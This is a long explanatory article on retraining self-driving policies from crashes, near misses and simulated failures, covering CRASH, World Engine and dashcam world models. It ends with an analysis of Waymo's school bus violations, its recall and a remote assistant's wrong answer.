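"Solvable" also means solvable by an expert that knows the future. A driver who cannot see a pedestrian about to step out may be unable to avoid a collision that such an expert would easily prevent. Some of the training scenarios may therefore still have been impossible for the policy to solve with the information it had. Mei and colleagues suggest replacing their single expert with a group of more advanced ones. This would improve the driving, but it would not solve the problem unless the experts had the same limited view as the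 policy.

*Ci Liang Makes Significant Progress in Adaptive Adversarial Training for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Ci and Xu, 2026) describes a training framework from the Harbin Institute of Technology that generates high-risk encounters in a controlled way for traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars.

### Crashes and near misses at Michigan

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan and its partners at Tsinghua University combined crashes with near misses in a study that *Nature Communications* published in 2026. University of Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Self-driving cars*, does not name the paper, but the authors, journal and year match *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning*, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues. The group had posted the software for that paper in July 2024.

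"Dense learning" builds on the group's earlier work on testing. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from simulated driving and joined the critical ones together. Long stretches of ordinary driving add random variation to the training signal and provide almost no information about safety. According to University of Michigan Engineering, the group's methods cut the distance needed for testing by 99.9%.

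The newer study concerns training. Liu says in the announcement that near misses were about a thousand times more common than crashes in simulated tests. A policy trained only on crashes learns which actions failed. Near misses add examples of actions that avoided a collision in similar danger, which is a more direct guide to what the policy should do.

A crash and a near miss that began in almost the same way are particularly useful together. If one car hit a cyclist and another, which braked half a second earlier, did not, the pair shows how much the timing of the braking mattered. Fahmy and colleagues used near-identical images in a similar way.

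A driving policy can also learn bad habits from near misses. If a car avoids a collision only because a cyclist swerved, a training score that counts only collisions gives it the same credit as a car that braked in good time. Engineers can correct for this by also penalising small distances or rewarding early braking, but a large penalty for closeness could make the car too hesitant to join a busy road.

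Liu says that training is more effective with both kinds of data than with crashes alone. The announcement supports the direction of this effect but doesn't show its size, because it gives no crash-only result for comparison. A fair comparison would also need to use equal amounts of data, as Fremont and colleagues did with TaxiNet. If near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes, adding them makes the training set much larger, and some of the gain could come just from having more examples.

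The best-known figure from the study is a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance. University of Michigan Engineering says the team achieved this in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility for automated vehicles. A caption in the same announcement gives the figure as "up to 90%", which would make it the best of several results. *Self-driving cars*, from the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation, which funded the study, also gives 90%. Neither account defines safety performance or states what the researchers compared the new vehicle with.

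"Safety performance" probably refers to the crash rate, which would have fallen by 90%. A vehicle that used to crash ten times in a set of tests would then crash once in the same tests. The term could also refer to a score that includes near misses or the severity of collisions.

The size of a reported improvement also depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, a vehicle crashes 100 times before any extra training, 20 times after training on crashes, and 10 times after training on both crashes and near misses. The combined training reduces crashes by 90% compared with no extra training, but by 50% compared with training on crashes only. Readers therefore can't tell from the 90% figure alone how much the near misses added.

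The figure also does not mean that the car would have 90% fewer crashes on public roads. Test facilities are too small, and tests too short, to cover the distance cars usually drive between crashes. Researchers can make dangerous encounters more frequent in tests, but to calculate an overall failure rate, they have to weight the results for each type of encounter by how often it occurs in traffic.

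### The seesaw problem

Liu offers the Michigan study as a response to what he calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a failure and fix it by training the system on simulated variations. Later, in Liu's words, "another unanticipated side of the same problem arises", or a completely new one does. Developers could redesign the neural network, but that is slow and expensive, so they usually change the training data. Liu thinks near misses are at least as useful as crashes, so he considers the instinct to add only more crashes a mistake.

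Liu describes the pattern from experience. The CRASH results are some of the clearest measurements of it, because Kulkarni and colleagues tested every version of the policy against every adversary. The next table shows part of the results for policies that practised only against the newest adversary.

| Policy | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 79% | 36% | 28% |
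| After cycle 1 | 40% | 87% | 61% | 64% |
| After cycle 2 | 32% | 29% | 67% | 17% |
| After cycle 3 | 66% | 75% | 32% | 70% |

After two cycles, the policy handled adversaries 1 and 2 fairly well but crashed in 67% of runs against adversary 3. Training against adversary 3 cut that rate to 32%, but it also raised the crash rates against the first two adversaries to 66% and 75%, undoing the earlier corrections.

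When a problem appears after retraining, testing the old version on it helps show whether retraining caused it. After the first retraining cycle, the policy crashed in 87% of runs against adversary 2. The original policy crashed in 79%, so most of this weakness existed before retraining and had gone unnoticed. Adversary 4 caused crashes in 70% of runs against the policy from cycle 3 but only 28% against the original, so retraining had created most of that weakness.

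If the weakness existed before retraining, finding it is progress, and the correction may have made the car safer overall. If retraining created it, the team should check what the new training data left out or return to the earlier version. A fleet operator that sees a new type of incident after an update can check whether the weakness is new by running the old software in a reconstruction of the incident.

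The table also overstates how serious the pattern would be on the road, because each adversary was trained to exploit the newest policy. Real drivers do not look for weaknesses in a car's latest software, so a weakness that a hostile driver could exploit in 70% of attempts might hardly ever matter in traffic.

In CRASH, bringing back old adversaries made the swings in crash rates smaller, although the rates still rose after two of the five cycles. The full method of Mei and colleagues lowered crashes in ordinary traffic as well as with an adversary. These results are averages, so later policies may still have failed on some recordings that earlier ones passed.

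Adding near misses to the training data should make the policy less likely to forget one type of danger while it learns another, because near misses come from many more situations than crashes do. They also keep successful manoeuvres in the data, which could discourage changes that prevent one crash but lose a safe response elsewhere.

The reported 90% improvement is encouraging, but it does not show that the seesaw has stopped. A vehicle could crash 100 times in a set of tests, all at junctions, and then crash 10 times after training, all while changing lanes. Its crashes would have fallen by 90%, but it would have developed a new type of failure. On the road this would usually be a good exchange, but the developers would have to train the vehicle again for lane changes, with the same risk of side effects. Evidence against the seesaw would be several successive rounds of training in which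 the crash rate fell for the targeted danger and did not rise for any other, including dangers not used in training.

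## World Engine's reconstruction of recorded driving failures

In the CRASH experiments, the driving policy received the other car's exact position and speed. A car on the road has to work from camera images, so a simulator that trains it must also show what its cameras would see after each action. World Engine is a training method that does this with recordings of real traffic. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried it on an experimental policy and on Huawei's commercial driving system. Their technical paper, *World Engine*, divides the method into four stages: finding failures, rebuilding the scenes, varying the traffic and retraining the policy.

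### Finding and rebuilding the scenes

The researchers trained a policy to imitate human drivers, using camera recordings from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs. They then gave it each recorded scene and ran its planned path in a simple simulator that represents road users as boxes on a map. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. They marked a scene as a failure if the policy's car hit something or left the road.

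The search can find failures in recordings that contain no real accident. A person drove the recording car, usually without incident, and the crash happens only when the policy takes over in simulation. Of the roughly 51,600 scenes used to train the policy, 5,340 (about one in ten) were failures. Some may be false alarms, since a recorded car following behind cannot brake for the policy's car.

To rebuild these scenes, the researchers used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. A program draws the blobs from the camera's position, compares the result with the real photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After many adjustments, it can also draw the street from positions where there was no camera.

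The colour of each pixel comes from the blobs along the line of sight, counted from the nearest:

pixel colour = Σ cᵢ αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. The terms in brackets give the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour and the second 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%.

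Each reconstruction used about 11 seconds of images and lidar measurements. The researchers gave every moving road user its own set of blobs, so they could move or remove a car without rebuilding the street. The pictures get less accurate as the policy's car moves away from the path the recording car drove. This is a drawback for training a policy to avoid a crash, because the policy may have to swerve away from that path.

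### Varying the traffic and scoring the driving

A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible result step by step, generated new paths for the other road users. The researchers used it to produce slightly different versions of the same encounter by shifting the end points of nearby road users' paths by up to a metre. They also used it to create conflicts by giving one of the vehicles nearest to the policy's car almost the same destination as that car.

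A program then discarded scenes that began with an unavoidable collision or in which a vehicle left the road. These checks are weaker than those of Mei and colleagues, who had an expert driver show that each crash was avoidable.

The policy then drove through the scenes and learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was

reward = C × D × (5P + 5T + 2K) / 12

C is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits one stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. D is 1 if the car stays where it may legally drive and 0 otherwise. P measures progress along the route, from 0 to 1. T is 1 if the car would take more than a second to hit anything at current speeds and 0 otherwise. K is 1 if the ride is comfortable and 0 otherwise.

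Because C and D multiply everything else, progress can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. The weights discourage both timid and reckless driving. A car that never moves can score 7/12, as can a car that makes full progress but comes within a second of a collision. A car that makes full progress with a safe margin and a comfortable ride scores 1.

To preserve the policy's performance in ordinary driving, the researchers mixed recorded human driving into the training data and penalized the policy more the further its choices moved from those of the original policy. They kept mainly the moments from the simulated drives when the policy failed or nearly failed.

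### Results on the public recordings

Li and colleagues tested the original and retrained policies on 288 difficult scenes from recordings they had kept out of training. Each policy drove each scene for four seconds in the photorealistic simulator and failed if it collided or left the road. The original policy failed in 26.34% of scenes and the retrained one in 11.11%, a relative reduction of 58%.

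World Engine also retrained the original policy on other kinds of data. The table gives a planning score out of 100 for ordinary scenes and two results for the difficult scenes. The planning score uses the same elements as the reward.

| Extra training data | Ordinary scenes: planning score | Difficult scenes: success | Difficult scenes: progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.64 | 73.66% | 46.71 |
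| Ordinary recordings | 87.69 | 69.63% | 51.02 |
| Recordings of failure scenes | 88.51 | 73.35% | 51.86 |
| Simulated replays of failure scenes | 82.61 | 87.20% | 32.49 |
| Simulated driving, traffic not varied | 88.53 | 77.96% | 56.74 |
| Simulated driving, traffic varied | 88.95 | 88.89% | 47.66 |

The researchers chose the test scenes because baseline policies tended to fail in them, which could make any policy that fails in different places look better than it is. But the policy retrained on ordinary recordings did worse than the original on the same scenes, so this selection effect is unlikely to explain the gain.

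Retraining on recordings of the failure scenes improved the policy's planning score in difficult scenes from 47.14 to 59.20, but did not make it succeed more often when it drove. In the planning test, the policy's decisions do not affect the images it sees next. When the policy drives, each small error changes the next image and can lead to a larger error.

Luo and colleagues found a wider gap between planning and driving in the model AutoVLA. Training on demonstrations raised its collision-free rate in planning tests from 26.1% to 57.9%, but when it controlled the simulated car, the share of runs in which it hit the pedestrian rose from 35.6% to 74.9%. Practice at controlling the car then cut that share to 12.3%.

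In the World Engine experiments, training on the simulated replays produced nearly the full gain in success, but the resulting policy made 30% less progress than the original and planned worse in ordinary scenes. Compared with simulated driving without varied traffic, varying the traffic raised success by 11 percentage points but lowered the progress score by 9 points, so part of that gain may also reflect more cautious driving. But the final policy made slightly more progress than the original, so slower driving does not explain its overall gain in success.

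The policy's planning score in ordinary scenes rose from 85.64 to 88.95. The researchers ran the driving test only on difficult scenes, so there is no matching measurement of how this policy drives in ordinary traffic.

*World Engine* also estimates that retraining helped as much as having about 14 times as much initial training data, according to a caption, or about ten times as much, according to the main text. The estimate extends a trend from policies trained on between about 12,000 and 103,000 scenes. The retrained policy had started with about 50,000 scenes, so 14 times as many would be about 700,000, or about seven times the largest set tested. Success in rare scenes was levelling off as the data grew, so a small difference in success corresponds to a large difference in data. The direct evidence supports a smaller claim, that the retrained policy beat one trained on twice as much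 data.

These results come from a single round of retraining. Further rounds tended to make the policy unstable. The researchers suspect that the network, with 58.3 million weights, was too small to absorb more corrections without disturbing what it had already learned. If so, a larger network might reduce Liu's seesaw problem, but they have not tested this.

### Results on Huawei's system

More than a million vehicles use Huawei's driving system. The researchers trained a base model for it on over 80,000 hours of driving, then retrained it on 1 million generated clips mixed with 5 million ordinary ones. They tested both versions in simulation, running them on the computer used in production cars. Each change in the table is relative to the base model.

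| Simulated test | Cases | Type of collision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 643 | With that vehicle | −45.5% |
| Rare encounters | 1,206 | With pedestrians and cyclists | −15.8% |
| Rare encounters | 1,206 | At intersections | −24.1% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | With moving road users | −13.2% |
| Ordinary driving | 10,986 | With stationary objects | −20.0% |

Ordinary driving therefore improved in this test, but less than the handling of cut-ins did. The project page presents 45.5% as the fall in the simulated collision rate, but that figure applies only to cut-ins. The percentages also don't show how many collisions there were. A fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5%, but the smaller one could easily be chance.

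The smaller gain for pedestrians and cyclists may be due to the simulated traffic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic model does not reproduce all real interactions well, particularly those with pedestrians and cyclists.

The only road results come from about 200 km of driving in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The safety driver never had to take over from the retrained model and took over once from the base model, which had tried to accelerate while another car was merging in front of it. This is very little evidence of a difference, because a model that needed one intervention per 200 km on average would still complete the distance without any about 37% of the time. The Shanghai runs show that the retrained model can drive a real car, but the measured reductions in collisions all come from simulation.

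### How well simulated images stand in for real ones

Gains in simulation are more likely to carry over to the road if a policy responds to simulated images as it does to real ones. *DecoupleGS* (2026) compares these responses by giving the driving network UniAD real photographs and several simulators' versions of the same scenes. UniAD's planned path had an average error of 0.76 metres with real photographs, 0.82 metres with the best simulator and between 0.94 and 1.15 metres with three others. The minimum time before a possible collision under its plans was 3.5 seconds with real photographs, 3.3 seconds with the best simulator and 2.4 to 2.9 seconds with the others.

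Before World Engine, a system called RAD also used Gaussian splatting to narrow this gap. *ParkingWorld* (2026) credits RAD with the first large-scale use of the technique for reinforcement learning in driving.

Realistic images cannot correct a flawed training method. In tests by Luo and colleagues with a real van, the version trained by controlling a simulated car was travelling at 4.4 metres per second when the dummy appeared, while the version trained only on demonstrations had already slowed to 2.9 metres per second. The researchers suggest that the simulator training had put too much weight on the first step of each plan and too little on the rest.

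### Simulators that imagine safe endings

A simulator can also be wrong about what happens next because of survivorship bias, the error of learning only from cases that turned out well. Driving logs may show a van pulling out dangerously, but somebody nearly always brakes in time. A network that learns how traffic moves from these logs can therefore learn that dangerous situations end safely.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests two such networks, Vista and GEM. Both are world models, which generate a video of what would happen if the car followed a given path. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave the networks one image from each of 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes, along with the path of the car carrying the camera. People who did not know which network had produced each video then judged whether it showed a collision.

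Even when the image came from half a second before the crash, Vista generated a collision in only 9% of scenes and GEM in 12%. Most often, the car departed from the path the researchers had specified, for instance by stopping. In other videos, the other vehicle kept pace so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. In one Vista video, a crossing van vanished.

A car that used these videos to choose between braking and driving on could easily rate both as safe. Training in such a simulator would do little to teach a policy to brake.

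To correct the bias, the researchers trained what they call a neutral world model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and dashcam footage of accidents. About 41% of the training clips showed a crash. They also changed how training counts errors. A cyclist about to be hit may fill only a small part of the picture, so a network can score well by getting the road and buildings right. The new method multiplies the error in each part of the picture by

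W = 1 + A

where A is larger in areas occupied by road users. The weight never falls below 1, so the network still has to reproduce the background.

The corrected model generated a collision in 86% of the crash scenes. It also generated one in 8% of 50 crash-free clips from the same dashcam collection, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes, none of the models generated collisions in more than 1%. Even a 1% rate could be a problem in use because crashes are so rare. If one moment in 10,000 leads to a crash, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every real crash.

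Vista and GEM differ from the corrected model in more than their training data, so the comparison does not show how much the crash videos contributed. The researchers tested the new weighting separately, but measured only how closely simulated road users followed prescribed paths.

They also used the models to choose between paths proposed by two driving policies in 200 benchmark scenes. Only one path in each scene was good. The average driving score was 0.637 out of 1 when they chose using Vista's videos and 0.783 when they used the corrected model's videos. Always choosing the good path would have scored 0.959.

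In a further test, a person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials. At ten moments in each trial, the models chose whether to brake or continue, but did not control the van. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the corrected model chose braking every time, while Vista did so 30% of the time. Before the crossing, Vista always correctly chose to continue, and the corrected model did so 90% of the time, with all three errors coming just before the dummy moved. The corrected model takes about 23 seconds to generate each short video, which is far too slow for driving but could be acceptable for preparing training scenes.

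Vehicles are less likely to vanish in World Engine's simulations, because its simulator tracks each vehicle's position and checks for collisions directly. But its simulated drivers also come from a learned model, so they may brake or make room more reliably than real drivers do. Giving one vehicle a conflicting destination partly counteracts this.

Developers can also obtain examples of bad outcomes without crash footage. In *SAFER* (2026), partly trained policies drive in a simulator until the full consequences of their mistakes have occurred, and an expert program labels every moment with the action it would have taken.

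### Locating the cause of a human takeover

Li and colleagues can find failures only in situations their cars have recorded. Luo and colleagues avoided this limit by inserting pedestrians into recorded streets, but they had to decide in advance which danger to add. Tests with a safety driver are another source of scenarios, because the driver's interventions, which engineers call disengagements, point to situations the policy may have handled badly.

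A takeover is hard to learn from directly. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 km between disengagements for self-driving cars in the United States, so engineers may have only one example of a problem. Drivers sometimes take over for no particular reason, and when the policy makes a mistake, the mistake often begins before the driver reacts.

Zhou and colleagues look for the cause by checking when another road user first did something unfamiliar to the policy. A network trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second later, and a program estimates how likely the actual position was. If the probability is below 0.01%, the program counts the behaviour as unfamiliar. It treats the earliest such moment as the start of the cause and discards the takeover if there is none.

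To test the filter, the researchers treated 2,400 moments of normal driving as if a driver had taken over for no reason. The filter correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them. When it considered only road users within 20 metres, the share rose to 99.7%.

For the other takeovers, the simulator replays the recording up to the point where the cause of the takeover begins. In some training runs, it also replays the unusual behaviour and then lets the road user react to the car. In others, a traffic model takes over from the recording before the unusual behaviour starts, so the behaviour probably won't recur. Training on both kinds of run keeps the policy from driving as if, for example, every pedestrian at that spot will suddenly run.

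The researchers examined 2,843 takeovers in Beijing and Guangzhou. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of an overtaking car cutting in sharply. They trained on no more than 5% of the cases and tested on all of them. Some tests used milder behaviour, such as a pedestrian speeding up slightly, to catch policies that had become too cautious.

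| Training scenes | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording replayed unchanged | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Varied from a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Varied from the detected cause | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the remaining runs, the car got stuck. Starting from a random moment prevented many collisions at crossings but left the car stuck in 39% of those tests. Starting from the detected cause reduced this to 18%. When the researchers varied the scenes only from the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved, presumably because the car was already in trouble by then.

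The experiment tested only decisions, because the policy received the positions of other road users directly and all the driving was simulated. Zhou and colleagues also define a cause as unusual behaviour by somebody else, and they exclude takeovers caused by faulty perception, such as a car failing to notice rubbish on the road. Their method would therefore offer little help with a failure like the one in Tempe, where the software repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian.

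## Waymo's software updates for stopped school buses

Li and colleagues measured World Engine's gains almost entirely in simulation. Waymo released its new software for handling stopped school buses to a robotaxi fleet that was already carrying passengers every day, and cameras on the buses recorded some of the robotaxis' behavior after the update.

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged sign that swings out from the driver's side. In Texas, a driver approaching a stopped bus that shows these signals must stop and wait, because children may be crossing the road. A robotaxi can break this law by failing to stop or by leaving too early.

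### From Atlanta to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about the incident. NHTSA investigators noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

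In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), lawyers for the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the bus, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo declined.

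Waymo had told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, and the lawyers complained that five of the 19 violations came after that assurance. But Waymo did not finish sending the update to its cars until 17 November. The last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the five violations do not show that the update failed, because those cars may still have been running the old software.

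The next violation came on 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete. A car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). The violation brought Waymo's total for the school year to 20 citations, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

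On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would pause operations during the hours the district had requested, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles.

The remedy in the December recall was the software update that every car had already received by 17 November, so by Waymo's account there had been only one fix. The district described the November update and the recall as two attempts to solve the problem. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety specialist, also counted the recall as a second failed fix (Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*).

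### What the update corrected

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear a path. The November update gave waiting for a bus with active signals priority over clearing a path.

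The fault was therefore a side effect of an earlier update. The software already had the features for priority vehicles, and Waymo says they caused this behaviour only after the prediction method changed. A regression test with a car waiting beside a loading school bus might have caught the problem before the August release, but only if the simulated bus led the software to make the same mistaken prediction.

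Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating why its cars were passing stopped buses more often. On 30 October, a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent change released outside the normal schedule. The last car received it eight weeks after the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

Waymo has not said publicly whether this update involved retraining. A programmer could change the order of two priorities by editing a rule. If a learned policy made the decision, engineers could change the scores used in its training or add examples of cars that remain stopped. Waymo told NHTSA only that the update corrected the priority and included "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses.

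The explanation also seems to cover only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by then, so Waymo had not linked at least seven of them to the fault. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said some cars did not stop at all.

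A car that never slows down may not have recognised the bus or its signals. Training the software to keep waiting would not fix that error, because the car never began to wait.

### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of the district's buses and parking lot. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said the session collected data on various light patterns and conditions.

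Such recordings could help with the violations that the recall did not explain. Buses from different manufacturers can have different lamps and flashing patterns, and a single camera image may capture a lamp between flashes. A network trained on few of these patterns might mistake a bus loading passengers for a parked one. But four hours in one parking lot cover only a small part of what the cars encounter on the road, such as a bus half hidden by traffic or facing into a low morning sun. Engineers would have to create those variations in simulation or find them in the fleet's recordings.

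Waymo has not disclosed whether or when it used the data for retraining. In January 2026, the company told an Austin television station that it was still "reviewing these learnings", in a statement quoted by Koopman. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate hearing that the company was developing fixes and had already added some to its software, according to The Verge (2026). Peña also said that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on lighting patterns, but did not connect that data to any particular fix. Koopman writes that Waymo created additional training data for this problem. This is a reasonable guess about the purpose of the session, but it does not confirm that any training took place.

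Hafezizadeh said that Waymo had "another two or three violations" after the session. These do not show that retraining failed, because labelling new recordings, training a network on them and testing the result could easily take longer than the few weeks before the violations occurred. Even after finding the cause, writing the change and approving it, Waymo needed 18 days to deliver the November hotfix.

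Hafezizadeh had offered the buses so that Waymo could test its software further. To use the session for both testing and collecting training data, Waymo would have had to keep some of the seven buses out of the training data and reserve them for testing.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them.

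At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, where people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

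The driving model had stopped correctly and sent the right question to remote staff, and it drove on only after receiving a false answer. If engineers rebuilt this encounter in a simulator and retrained the model to stay stopped, they would have to train it to disregard that answer. A model that generally disregards such answers can't use remote help when it needs it, for instance to get past a bus that has broken down.

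Retraining could still make this kind of incident rarer. If the model became better at recognising flashing lights and stop arms, the car would need a remote worker's help less often. The model could also learn to send a second request when the worker's answer contradicts the camera footage. But the remote worker would be just as likely to make a mistake.

The two sources of error add up:

violation rate = u + a × w

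Here u is the share of stopped buses that the car passes unlawfully without asking a worker, a is the share for which it asks, and w is the share of those questions where a wrong answer leads the car to drive on. In a hypothetical example, a fleet meets 1,000 loading buses. It passes 4 unlawfully without asking and asks a worker in 100 cases. Workers wrongly clear it in 2% of those cases, which makes 4 + 2 = 6 violations. Retraining halves the car's own errors to 2 but makes it more cautious, so it asks in 300 cases. With the same 2% error rate, workers now cause 6 violations, and the total rises to 8 even though the driving model has improved.

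Reducing w requires changing how the remote staff work. Waymo could show them a longer video, train them on different kinds of bus, or require a second person to agree before a car passes a school bus. The right choice depends on why the employee answered "No", and the preliminary account does not include the reason. If the employee saw a still image taken between flashes, the correction would be different than if they hurried through a clear video.

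A hand-written rule could treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show, as Koopman suggests. Under this rule, the car on East Oltorf Street would not have needed to ask its question. But cars would also wait for empty buses parked at the side of the road, so they would need a safe way to turn around or get help.

The mistaken answer could also damage later training. If engineers used remote workers' answers to label camera images, this one would train a network to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as inactive. Engineers would have to check the answers against the rest of the recording before using them.

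NHTSA had asked about remote assistance before this incident. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, asked what role remote workers played around stopped school buses, what criteria they used to let a car proceed, and how Waymo made changes to their interface.

### The federal recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, the agency examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Here it will also look for the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that the vehicles make up nearly three quarters of those Waymo owns.

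NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The agency has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. The query could lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but opening it does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

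Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

### Why the counts are hard to compare

The two statements can both be true. If violations continued through the winter and then stopped, most of them would have happened after the update, and there would be no citations after March.

NHTSA's majority rules out the possibility that the update ended the violations, but it does not show that the update had no effect. Waymo's cars widely used the faulty software for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November. Allowing for holidays, about 35 school weeks passed between then and the opening of the query. Suppose there had been one incident a week before the update and the update cut that rate by 70%. If NHTSA had counted throughout both periods, it would have found 9 incidents before the update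 and

35 × 0.3 = 10.5

after it. Most incidents would have followed an update that prevented more than two-thirds of them. If Waymo's cars also drove more miles each week in the later period, an even larger improvement could have produced the same majority.

The Austin figures allow a rougher but more direct comparison. The school weeks in the table are estimates that exclude a week at Thanksgiving, two weeks in winter and the summer break.

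| Period | School weeks | Recorded | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of school year to mid-November 2025 | 13 | 19 violations | 1.5 |
| 17 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5.5 | 5 violations | 0.9 |
| April to early November 2026 | 20 | No citations, according to Waymo | 0 |

At the autumn rate, there would have been about eight violations in the 5.5 school weeks after the update, but there were five. Even if the update had changed nothing, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing five or fewer, so the drop is weak evidence of improvement. Counting all eight calendar weeks, including the holidays, would raise the expected number to about 12 and lower that chance to about 2%. The update would then seem to have worked, though much of the apparent drop would come from days without school buses.

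Waymo's statement about the period since March would be much stronger evidence. At the winter rate, there would be about 18 violations in 20 school weeks. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without any would put the rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the autumn rate. But such a drop would more likely be due to changes Waymo made during the winter or spring than to the November update. Those changes could have included retraining, new instructions for remote workers or routes that avoided buses, and each would give a different reason to expect the record to last.

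Violations can also occur without citations. The first event that Waymo traced to the priority fault did not lead to a citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring. A citation requires a camera to record the car, someone to review the footage and the police to act on it, which can take time. The Austin lawyers learned of three violations between 18 and 20 November, although the latest had happened on 14 November. A count for the most recent weeks can therefore be too low.

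The number of recorded violations also depends on which buses have cameras. Austin has them on all 519 of its buses. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations, and the Los Angeles district told Education Week (2026) that it had none on record. Koopman suspects that many more happened in places where buses have no cameras. If so, installing cameras in another city would make Waymo's record look worse even if its cars were improving.

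### Comparison with human drivers

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman argues they were much worse. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers in an area with about 700,000 residents, or roughly one for every 100 people.

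That comparison is biased against robotaxis, because a taxi that works all day meets more school buses than a car that is parked most of the day. If each robotaxi met 12 times as many stopped buses as the average resident did, the two violation rates per encounter would be the same. Waymo's claim has the same weakness until the company publishes how often its cars meet stopped buses and how often they pass them.

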